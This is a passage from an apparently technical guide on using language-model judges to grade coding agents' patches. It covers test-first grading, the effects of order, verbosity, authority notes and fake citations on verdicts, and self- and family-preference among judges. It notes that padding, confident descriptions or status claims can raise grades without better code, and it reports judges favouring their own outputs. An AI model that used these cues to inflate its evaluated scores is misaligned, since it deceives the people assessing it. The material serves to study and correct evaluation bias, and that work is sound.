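Letting the tests decide correctness is the surest way to keep appearance out of the verdict. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six judges the official test results for 122 patches written by GPT-5.4. Two of the judges classified every patch correctly, and three others improved at both catching bad patches and accepting good ones. The same tests defined which patches were correct, so a judge only had to copy the result.

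Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the good patches even though it had the test results. Guo and colleagues examined wrong rejections on a separate set of patches and found that the judges had cited test failures where the record showed passes. They recommend using a fixed rule to act on clear test results instead of asking a small model to read them. Simpler checks, such as whether the code compiles, should also be handled by a fixed rule, as the merge-conflict judge's mistakes showed.

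Letting the judge run code does not ensure that it tests the program under review. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra as its model, 300 programs to review and let it run Python. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it tested only its own fixed version of the program. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18% of those labelled correct.

To run tests first, an evaluation needs a working environment and good tests for every task. Model-written tests are a weak substitute. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 82% of patches that failed such a test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable.

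The test software can also be faulty. Farrag found that the code Jin and Chen released for checking one set of programs defined the tests but never called them, so it passed all 533 supposedly correct programs and 252 buggy ones. Even tests that run properly miss bugs, as METR's maintainers found. Of the 424 programs that Farrag's stronger checks had labelled correct, 79 later proved defective, some only for extremely large or small numbers. One search confirmed 39 of these defects, and in 29 cases a judge had already named the fault when rejecting the program. It is therefore worth letting the judge report a bug in a passing patch, provided it names an input that triggers the bug. The evaluator can then run the patch on that input before changing the verdict.

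### Grading quality only among passing patches

Once the tests have removed the failing patches, a judge can grade the rest for quality. Since these patches all passed, test results can't explain differences in their grades. The judge may still notice bugs in them, but there should be fewer.

Judging quality among programs that work is hard. In AxiomBench, existing judging methods running on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each program a single score from 0 to 5 for both correctness and quality. Wang and colleagues measured their success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no classification and 0 for guessing. The simplest method reached 0.35 to 0.40 at telling working programs from broken ones. The judges reached only 0.05 to 0.15 at picking out the best-written programs among those that worked.

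Measures of textual similarity to the reference program did better on quality, at 0.25 to 0.33. They had an advantage because the untidy programs were altered versions of good ones and so tended to differ more from the reference. The judges were also at a disadvantage because they gave low scores overall and used a single scale, which could not show that a program was well written but wrong. A judge that graded only quality might do better, but the study did not test this.

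The main cost of grading only passing patches is that it compares agents on different sets of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and hard tasks tend to produce messier code:

| | Easy tasks passed | Average quality | Hard tasks passed | Average quality | Average over all passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 8.0 | 40 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Agent B | 40 | 7.5 | 0 | – | 7.5 |

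Agent A wrote better code on the tasks that both agents passed, but Agent B has the higher average because A's average also includes the hard tasks that B failed. An evaluator can compare the two on their shared tasks, where A leads by 8.0 to 7.5, but this discards half of A's passing patches and all evidence about hard tasks. The shared set also shrinks quickly with more agents. If five agents each passed 60% of tasks independently, all five would pass only about 8% of them. In practice the overlap would be larger, because agents tend to pass the same easy tasks.

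Another option is to measure the share of all tasks on which the patch both passes the tests and meets a quality standard. FrontierCode's pass rate works roughly this way. This measure scores every agent on the same tasks, but an agent can raise its score by solving more tasks without writing better code. Reporting this share alongside the quality comparison on shared tasks lets readers distinguish the two kinds of improvement.

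### Separate calls, with or without the test results

If a judge grades correctness and tidiness in one reply, the first grade is part of the context when it generates the second. A judge that has just written "this patch is broken" may then grade the patch's naming more harshly. Grading each criterion in a separate call prevents this, but grading 500 patches on ten criteria then takes 5,000 calls instead of 500.

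Separate calls also solve only part of the problem, because the judge still sees the whole patch in every call. The judges in Moon and colleagues' experiments graded only correctness, and comments and names still influenced them. None of these studies compares separate calls with a combined one, so an evaluator should run the two-by-two test with each before paying for the extra calls.

The evaluator must also decide whether to show the judge the test results. For style criteria it is usually safer to hide them, along with any claim in the agent's description that all tests pass. The judge doesn't need the results to assess whether a name is clear, and they could influence the grade. The size of that influence is unknown, since Guo and colleagues and Farrag measured only verdicts on correctness. An evaluator can measure it by having the judge grade each patch twice for tidiness, once after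 being told that the tests passed and once after being told that they failed. If the average grade over many patches is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, the reported results are affecting the grade, because the code is the same.

A judge that is looking for bugs without seeing the test results may reject working code over a fault that a test has already ruled out. Showing the results may help less than expected. When Farrag gave the judge the results of running the examples in each requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and after the label corrections the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Farrag also cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

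Showing the judge the test results may also make it less likely to look for bugs that the tests missed. The experiment by Guo and colleagues could not detect this, because it counted every patch that passed the official tests as correct. To find bugs, the evaluator could show the judge both the tests and their results, so that it can look for behaviour the tests don't cover. The evaluator could ask about style in a separate call that leaves out the tests and results.

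## Testing for order, length and labelling effects

A judge's verdict can change even when the code stays the same, because a language model's reply depends on the whole prompt. The order of the patches, the agent's description of its work, and the patch author's name, if the prompt includes it, can each change a close decision. An evaluator can measure these effects by changing one factor at a time and keeping the code the same.

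### Twelve prompt cues

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran such a test on the pairs in *CodeJudgeBench*, where the correct answer is known: 2,103 for code generation, 2,409 for code repair and 840 for test writing. They tried twelve cues. For the position cue, the judge sees each pair in both orders. The other eleven are short notes in the prompt about the answers, such as:

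- **Authority:** the first answer follows a standard expert handbook, and the second takes an unusual approach.
- **Verbosity:** the first answer is long and highly detailed, and the second is concise.
- **Distraction:** the first answer has rich formatting and engaging trivia, and the second is plain.
- **Model name:** the first answer comes from the well-known model AlphaCode2, and the second from an anonymous system.

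The notes are the same for every pair, regardless of what the answers contain. For example, the verbosity cue labels the first answer as long without adding any text to it.

Two of the judges, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, are small open models with about three and four billion parameters. The third is a GPT model whose version the paper does not specify.

### Why the same cue helps and harms

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct answer in code generation. The last two columns follow from the two before them.

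| Note about the first answer | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Average accuracy | Verdicts for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% | 77% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 52.4% | 64% |
| Has rich formatting and trivia | 54.7% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 52% |
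| Is long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 29% |

The first row shows that position alone makes the judge favour the first answer. Adding the authority note made the judge choose the first answer 77% of the time instead of 58%. This raised its accuracy by 17 points when the correct answer came first and lowered it by 20 points when the correct answer came second, but the judge did not become any better or worse at reading code.

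The verbosity note had the opposite effect, because the judge avoided the answer that the note called long. Averaged over both orders, neither note changes accuracy by more than two points. If the correct answer always came first, authority notes would appear to raise accuracy and verbosity notes to lower it.

This judge is an extreme case. Its average accuracy was 52.6%, so it could barely tell the answers apart and the note could easily sway it. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.5% without a note and was less easily swayed. Without a note, 46% of its verdicts favoured the first answer, a slight lean towards the second. The authority note raised that share only to 50%, and the verbosity note lowered it to 39%. But Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of items, and its accuracy figures exclude the rest.

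Cues sway a judge most when the decision is hard. A note calling the first answer a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on hard repairs from 43% to 62% when that answer was correct, and lowered it from 55% to 37% when it was wrong. On easy repairs, the same note changed accuracy by about three points or less. Comparing two competent patches for the same issue is more like judging the hard repairs.

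### The fall from 77.46% to 62.51%

In the paper, the GPT-based judge's accuracy on test writing falls from 77.46% without a note to 62.51% with the model-name note. The introduction attributes this fall to the distraction note, but the results table gives 60.96% for that note. Accuracy is 61.72% with the verbosity note and 69.32% with the authority note. To limit costs, the researchers tested this judge only with the correct answer first, so a change in accuracy can't be distinguished from a change in which answer the judge favours.

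A more serious problem is that every overall result for the GPT judge equals Qwen3-4B's result with the correct answer first, plus a constant. The constant is 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for repair and 19.03 for test writing, and the match holds to the second decimal place for all 36 figures. For example, the GPT judge's fall from 77.46% to 62.51% is exactly the same size as Qwen3-4B's fall from 58.43% to 43.48%. Two separately measured models would almost never match this closely, so the GPT table probably contains an error. Until Zhao and colleagues explain the match, only the results for the two small models count as evidence.

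### Results from current judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges with data from CALM, the set of bias tests that *Bias in the Loop* adapts to code. The data is mostly general questions and answers, with some programming. The judges were two models from the original CALM study and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

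A judge may also change its verdict when it simply sees the same prompt again. The researchers therefore subtract these chance changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

If 14% of verdicts change after a swap and 4% change on a repeat, the excess is 10 points. The table gives approximate values, calculated from the paper's rounded rates:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | The five 2026 judges |
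|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| A famous model's name goes on the worse answer, a weak model's on the better | 10 | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Redundant padding goes on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| A fake citation goes on the better answer | 7 | 13 | 28 to 37 |

Order and model names hardly affect the newer judges, but padding and fake citations have more effect on them than on the older ones. Part of the increase may be justified, since padding makes an answer worse and an invented source is a reason to distrust it.

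The result depends heavily on whether the evaluator adds the cue to the better or the worse answer. Padding the worse answer produced an excess of only 0 to 3 points in the 2026 judges, so a test that padded only worse answers would have missed the effect. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability instead of text. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised these models' typical accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. As with the authority note, the judges were reacting to the cue and not reading the answers more or less carefully.

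Some judges still show order effects. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far each of 21 judges was from choosing the first answer half the time. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Among the judges also tested for consistency, the typical one changed 9% of its verdicts on ordinary chat questions when the order of the answers was swapped, and 17% on a harder set that includes coding.

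The closest evidence on real code comes from the developers' choices that Mittal and colleagues collected. Their accuracy figures imply that GPT-5 changed its verdict on about 14% of code completions and 24% of edits when the order of the two options was swapped, and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 18% and 28%. These figures include changes that happened by chance, and both models are more than a year old. None of these studies tests the newest judges on pairs of patches, so an evaluator has to run the swap test on the judge they are using.

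### An order-swap example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of patches, one by a new agent and one by an old agent, and sees each pair in both orders. It prefers the same patch both times in 70 pairs. In the other 30 its verdict flips: in 24 it chooses whichever patch comes first, and in six whichever comes second. Three numbers describe the result:

- **Flip rate:** 30 of 100, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%.
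- **Direction of the flips:** 24 of 30, or 80%, favour the first patch, with an interval of about 63% to 90%.
- **First-place rate:** over all 200 verdicts, the judge chose the first patch 70 + 2 × 24 = 118 times, or 59%.

The flip rate and the first-place rate can differ sharply. If 15 flips had favored the first position and 15 the second, the first-place rate would be 50%, but the judge's verdict would still have changed with the order on 30 pairs.

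A sign test measures how likely an uneven split is to arise by chance. If flips were equally likely to favour either position, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tries (p ≈ 0.0014). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies this test to two older judges on 29 questions each. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 questions (p = 0.024), while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

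Some of the 30 flips are probably random. Random flips should favour the first and second patch equally often. Six flips favour the second patch, so about six of those favouring the first are probably random too. That leaves about 18 due to a preference for whichever patch is shown first. To check this estimate, the evaluator can show the judge the same 100 pairs twice in the same order. If the estimate is right, about 12 verdicts should change.

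The evaluator then has to decide how the flips count. Say the new agent wins 42 of the 70 consistent pairs and loses 28:

| Method | New agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| One order only, new agent always first | (42 + 24) / 100 = 66% |
| One order only, new agent always second | (42 + 6) / 100 = 48% |
| Both orders, each flip counts as a tie | (42 + 15) / 100 = 57% |
| Both orders, flips left out | 42 / 70 = 60% |

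If the judge saw each pair in only one order, that order would decide which agent appeared better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting each flip as a tie, which keeps all 100 pairs and treats the agents equally. Leaving the flips out gives a cleaner result for a smaller and probably easier set, so an evaluator who does this should also state that the result covers only 70% of pairs. A full report might read: "The new agent won 57% of comparisons, with flips counted as ties. The judge reversed itself on 30 of 100 pairs and favoured the first patch in 24 of them."

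If the judge may declare a tie, there are more outcomes to count. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates pairs with the same winner in both orders, a tie in both orders, a tie in only one order, and a full reversal. Ties in both orders are consistent but need to be reported separately, because a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent without ever picking the better code.

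A pointwise judge sees only one patch, but the order of the material in its prompt may still affect its verdict. To test this, the evaluator can shuffle the rubric's criteria or the files in the diff, or move the reference solution from before the patch to after it, and count how many verdicts change.

### Matched pairs for length

To test for length effects, the evaluator needs two versions of a patch that differ only in length, because ordinary long and short patches also differ in many other ways. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length differences and verdicts (below 0.011 for every judge), but this result is hard to interpret. A correlation across ordinary pairs does not hold quality constant, so a bias toward padding and a bias against rambling could cancel out.

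*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests judges on matched pairs in which either the longer answer contains added filler or the shorter answer lacks something it needs. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, Claude leaned slightly against them, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five preferred the complete answer to the incomplete one in 88–100% of cases. Using both kinds of pairs helps distinguish a preference for length itself from a preference for useful content.

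The same design works for code. For the kernS bug, an evaluator could start with a good patch and make these changes one at a time:

| Change | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|
| Add comments that repeat what the code does | Leave the correctness grade alone; perhaps lower the readability grade |
| Lengthen the agent's description and leave the diff alone | Leave every grade for the code alone |
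| Reorganise an unrelated file | Lower the grade for scope |
| Remove the test for the crash | Lower the grade for testing |

Running the tests on each version confirms that the first three changes do not affect the code's behaviour. The evaluator should make the same changes to a broken patch, because a judge that rewards comments does the most harm when it rewards them on bad code. As in the two-by-two test, the useful figure is the average change over many patches.

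### Separating the patch from its description

Agents usually submit a patch with a description, which may be long, confident and wrong. In chat, judges favoured explanation more than developers did. The simplest control is to hide the description from the judge when it grades the code, and to grade the description in a separate call if it matters.

Removing the description can also remove useful facts. For example, it may explain that an odd-looking line works around a bug in another library, and a judge without that information may reject a sound patch. As a compromise, the evaluator can reduce every description to a short, standard form that states what changed, why, and any known limits.

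To measure how much a patch's description affects its grade, the evaluator can write two accurate descriptions for each patch, one plain and one long and confident, and have the judge grade the same diff with each. If the average code-quality grade is 6.8 with the plain description and 7.4 with the long, confident one, the wording raised the average by 0.6 points. An agent that always wrote descriptions that way would get those points without writing better code.

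### Removing author labels

The judge doesn't need the author's identity to assess a patch. An agent's name can appear in the commit message, the branch name, a line at the end of the description or a comment in the code, and a script can remove most of these mentions. It should also remove claims about status, such as "approved by a senior engineer" or "revised version", because the judge cannot check them. In *Bias in the Loop*, such claims affected the small judges more than the model name did.

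An evaluator can then check whether labels would have mattered by adding false ones. The judge grades each patch with no label, the name of a well-known agent, the name of an unknown agent, and a neutral note such as the submission date. The neutral note is necessary because adding any text can change a few verdicts. For the models that return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues found that notes about an assistant's identity, such as its gender or religion, changed no more verdicts than a note calling the assistant a software engineer, so without that control the identity notes would have appeared to matter in themselves.

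### When a longer patch deserves a lower score

A judge that ignored length completely would review code poorly, because unnecessary lines give people more to read and maintain. Maintainers complained to METR about verbose patches. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, describes a recurring finding that such code is longer than necessary. In one benchmark it covers, agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the code becomes more verbose in most runs.

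Some standard corrections for length are unsuitable for code. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that estimates how much an answer's length contributes to its win rate and removes that contribution. The method was useful for chatbots because judges gave long answers undeserved credit. For patches, it would also remove the penalty that an agent deserves for adding 200 lines where 20 would do.

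It is better to make the penalty for unneeded changes explicit. A cap on changed lines can catch the worst cases without a model, and the evaluator can add a criterion asking the judge to name the lines that the task didn't need. A person can then check an objection to a duplicated helper or an unrelated file. A judge that lowers the grade only because a patch is long may be penalizing one that is the right size for a large task. The evaluator can test for this with patches that have to be long, such as a fix that changes the same call in 30 files. A sound judge should accept that fix but reject a 30-line patch for a task that needed only three lines.

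## Testing for favouritism towards the judge's own model family

SWE Atlas uses Claude Opus 4.5 to grade agents' work, including work by another Claude model. If Claude agents score well, the judge may be favouring models from its own family, or the agents may have written better code. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for related models, usually from the same developer. To measure either, an evaluator needs a standard of quality that does not depend on the judge.

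### Splitting a one-point gap

Suppose a judge grades patches from its own family and from others, and maintainers grade the same patches without knowing who wrote them:

| | Own family's patches | Other families' patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Maintainers' average | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

The maintainers also find the family's patches better, by 0.6 points. The rest of the judge's gap is the estimate of bias:

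(8.0 − 7.0) − (7.1 − 6.5) = 0.4

General leniency doesn't affect the result, because it raises both of the judge's averages equally. But the subtraction assumes that one point on the judge's scale equals one point on the maintainers' scale. If the judge spreads its grades more widely, so that a one-point difference in the maintainers' grades becomes 1.5 points in the judge's, a real difference of 0.6 would appear as 0.9, and only the remaining 0.1 would be bias.

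The estimate also needs a lot of data. If the difference between the judge's and the maintainers' grades has a standard deviation of 2 points across patches, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.4 runs from about 0 to 0.8, even with 200 patches in each group.

### Tasks with a known right answer

Tests can provide an independent standard for whether code works. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and short programming problems. To separate merit from bias, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

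When the largest models chose their own answer on the programming and factual questions, it was the correct one 81–89% of the time. But large models still chose their own program in roughly 50–75% of the cases where it was wrong and the other was right.

An invented example shows how both can be true. The judge's own program is the correct one in 80 of 100 pairs. The judge chooses its own program in 78 of those 80 pairs, and in 12 of the 20 where that program is wrong. It is therefore right in 78 of the 90 pairs (87%) where it prefers its own program, but it also prefers its own program in 60% of the pairs where that program is wrong.

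Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly have good reason to prefer their own output. The high percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because in the example, a judge that always chose its own program without reading either one would be right 80% of the time. The 60% doesn't prove favouritism either, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when judging, and would then prefer any program with the same mistake, whoever wrote it. In the experiment, judges made fewer of these wrong choices when they reasoned for longer before the verdict.

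A better test also measures how the judge treats other models' failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for rubric grading, with code among the material. They took 177 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and turned each of the 5,685 hidden tests into a yes-or-no criterion. For each of 12 judges, they then calculated

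ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. The researchers report similar results for judges grading other models from their own family. A judge can therefore show favouritism even on a criterion as definite as a test if it has to predict the result instead of running the test.

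GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio of 20 means that it passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures, since it cannot have passed more than 100% of its own. The published interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it treats the tests as independent, although one bad program can fail dozens of them.

Strong models also tend to fail on hard problems, where anyone's mistakes are difficult to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the groups that contained its failures, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 among the hardest programs, so difficulty explains more of the effect for GPT-oss-120B than for GPT-5. This control can't rule out that GPT-5 repeated its own misreadings rather than favouring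 its own programs, but either would inflate a benchmark score.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) asked four models to accept or reject edits that a program had confirmed would fix the models' own drafts. They found little or no self-preference, but the drafts were text written to follow instructions, not code.

### Gold judgments

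Quality criteria such as readability need a different standard, such as a gold judgment, which is a verdict that researchers treat as correct, usually by combining several judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to judge general questions, translations and factual answers, none of them specifically about code. They measured bias as the win rate that the judge being tested gave its own answers, minus the win rate of those answers under the gold judgments.

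In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. When Llama judged the same answers, Qwen's win rate was 50.0%, so Qwen looks slightly biased towards itself. But the gold win rate was 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Differences of two points could be chance in a sample of 500 questions, but the example shows that the choice of standard can reverse the conclusion.

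Poor judgement can also look like self-preference on this measure. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points above the gold rate when judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it chose at random, it would give itself a 50% win rate, an excess of 42 points, without favouring itself. Before measuring bias, an evaluator should therefore check that the judge can tell clearly good patches from clearly bad ones.

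Gold judgments made by models also contain errors. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the gold verdict matched the human verdict 74% of the time. If the gold judges share the tested judge's bias, subtracting their verdicts removes that bias from the estimate, so a biased judge looks fair.

### Regression with self and family terms

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the standard and fitted a statistical model. In simplified form it is

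judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

The term a is the judge's general leniency, and β accounts for the judge spreading its scores more or less widely than people do, which simple subtraction cannot account for. Self-preference is γ and family preference is λ. For example, if a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if a model from another family wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

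The data consisted of 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models and did not cover code. Three people rated each answer or summary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs and those of other models in their families higher than the human scores could explain. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

Human disagreement weakens this method. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Random error in the human scores makes the estimate of β too small, so γ includes some of the real difference in quality. Suppose the true β is 1 and the judge's own answers are 0.6 points better. If noise halves the estimated β, 0.3 points of real quality will look like bias. This error exaggerates self-preference in models that write better than average and understates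 it in weaker ones. A study of patches would therefore need several maintainers to rate each patch.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

A panel of judges from different families makes another comparison possible without a separate standard of quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers by all four families. They then checked whether each family did better with its own judge than with the other three. A win counts as 1, and a verdict that reverses when the answers swap places counts as half:

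| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Measuring bias by comparing a judge's win rate for its own family with its win rate for the others would have been misleading. The Qwen judge gave Qwen a win rate of 62% and the other families an average of 46%, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi almost exactly the same win rate as the others. The gaps differ mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When different judges score the same answers, Qwen and Yi benefit equally from a judge of their own family.

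The average difference of 6.7 points still overstates how much a judge adds to its own family's score. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that favours its own family also lowers the other families' win rates, so favouritism by rival judges lowers the figures in the third column. If every judge raised its own family's win rate by the same amount b, the difference would be b + b/3. A difference of 6.7 points would then mean a gain of about 5 points from the family's own judge and a loss of about 1.7 points from rival judges.

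Neither figure necessarily applies to current coding judges. The models were so old or small that 55% of their verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Awuni and colleagues used open-ended questions and did not test code or closed models. Family preference can also be smaller. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

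The same design works well for patches. Every judge in the panel grades the same patches from every model family. The evaluator corrects for each judge's general leniency, then compares the grades each family gets from its own judge with the grades it gets from the others.

### Labels, style and familiarity

A model's answer keeps its style even when the model's name is hidden. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, judges on average assigned about twice as much probability to the words of a related model's answer as to those of an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61% in their statistical model. This does not establish that familiarity caused the preference, because familiar answers might also be better in ways the judge recognises.

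*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a related possibility, that a model may favour its own output because it writes in a style it considers good, and not because the output is its own. For example, a model might prefer many short helper functions, write patches that way, and give the same credit to any agent that does so. This would still be unfair to agents that follow a project's conventions when those differ from the model's preferred style.

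An experiment with code suggests that labels alone have little effect. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents rated 25 Python snippets with randomly assigned author labels: Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no author. The agents did not rate code labelled as their own company's more favourably. Because the labels were random, the experiment could not detect a preference for code that the agent's own family had actually written.

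Rewriting both answers in one style is a more direct control. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the excess win rate Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. An automatic formatter can standardise a patch's layout without changing what the code does. Names, comments and structure are harder to standardise because they are part of what a quality judge has to grade.

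A judge might also prefer model-written work in general. If an evaluation compares only patches by a related model with patches by a person, it cannot distinguish a preference for the judge's own family from a preference for any model's style. A coding evaluation can separate the two by including patches by people, by models in the judge's family and by unrelated models.

### Reviews of real pull requests

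Coding agents already review a great deal of their own products' work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent pull requests with at least one review by an AI product. The same product had both written and reviewed 208,145 of them, or 84%. Four products had enough reviews of both kinds to compare:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, same product | Comments per pull request, other products |
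|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

Three of the four reviewers made 58–65% more comments on their own pull requests than on others, whereas favouritism might be expected to produce fewer objections. Most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with many comments, and the two distributions otherwise overlapped heavily.

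These counts are weak evidence against favouritism, because the pull requests may have differed in size, language and quality. A reviewer could also make ten minor comments on a pull request it judges to be good and raise a single fatal objection to another. Products don't correspond exactly to model families either, since one product may use several models and two products may share one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore draw no causal conclusion.

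They suggest a more informative experiment in which known models review pull requests that do the same thing, with the authors hidden and the names, formatting or structure altered. Planting known bugs would also show whether a reviewer is more likely to miss mistakes made by related models.

### Using a judge from another family

The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any of the agents. But if a benchmark includes agents from every leading developer, the only unrelated judges may be weaker models. On programming problems, Chen, Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a model's success at writing correct programs and its success at recognising them. Replacing a strong related judge with a weak unrelated one may therefore remove some bias but add more errors.

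Pombal and colleagues point out that models from different companies may also resemble each other, because their training data is similar or because one was trained on another's output. They cite work in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated. Evaluators should therefore test for favouritism even when the judge and the model it assesses come from different companies.

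### Why a panel can keep a bias

Suppose five judges grade a patch, and only the judge from the same model family as the agent that wrote it grades it 0.4 points too high. Averaging the five grades reduces the bias to 0.08 points. If all five grade it 0.4 points too high because they like the same elaborate style, the average is also 0.4 points too high. Adding judges therefore reduces only the errors that differ between them.

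Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They tested this on instructions that a program could check, not on code. The judge from the same family as the model being graded decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which is most likely on close cases.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. To measure how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used the formula

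effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Even with unlimited judges, it could not exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the best member, because Kohli picked it using the same results, whereas an evaluator has to choose a judge in advance. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

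The material was not code, so the figure of 2.2 does not carry over directly to patches. An evaluator can calculate the equivalent figure for code from patches that maintainers have labelled. If three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, they provide only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 effective votes, so the two extra judges add little. Human reviewers are useful because they are less likely to share the models' mistakes.

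### Leaving out the related judge

Another option is to exclude each judge when its own family is graded. This removes direct self-preference, but agents then face different panels. Suppose three agents write equally good patches, while judge A typically gives such work 6 out of 10, judge B gives it 7 and judge C gives it 8:

| Agent's family | Remaining judges | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 7.5 |
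| B | A and C | 7.0 |
| C | A and B | 6.5 |

The agents appear to differ by up to a full point only because their judges differ in strictness. Agent A scores higher because the harshest judge does not score it. Excluding judges could also leave one agent with less accurate judges than the others. With yes-or-no verdicts, the two remaining judges may tie.

To correct for differences in strictness, the evaluator can have all three judges grade a common set of patches written by people or by agents outside the three families. The evaluator then subtracts each judge's average on that set from its other grades. In the example, this makes the three agents' scores equal again. The correction assumes that each judge is equally strict with all kinds of patches, so the common set should resemble the patches in the benchmark.

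Evaluators can have every judge grade every patch, then calculate each agent's score with and without the judges from its own model family. If the agents' ranking doesn't change, direct family preference probably isn't determining it. If it does, the evaluator should report both results and have maintainers grade a sample of the patches involved.

### Narrower criteria

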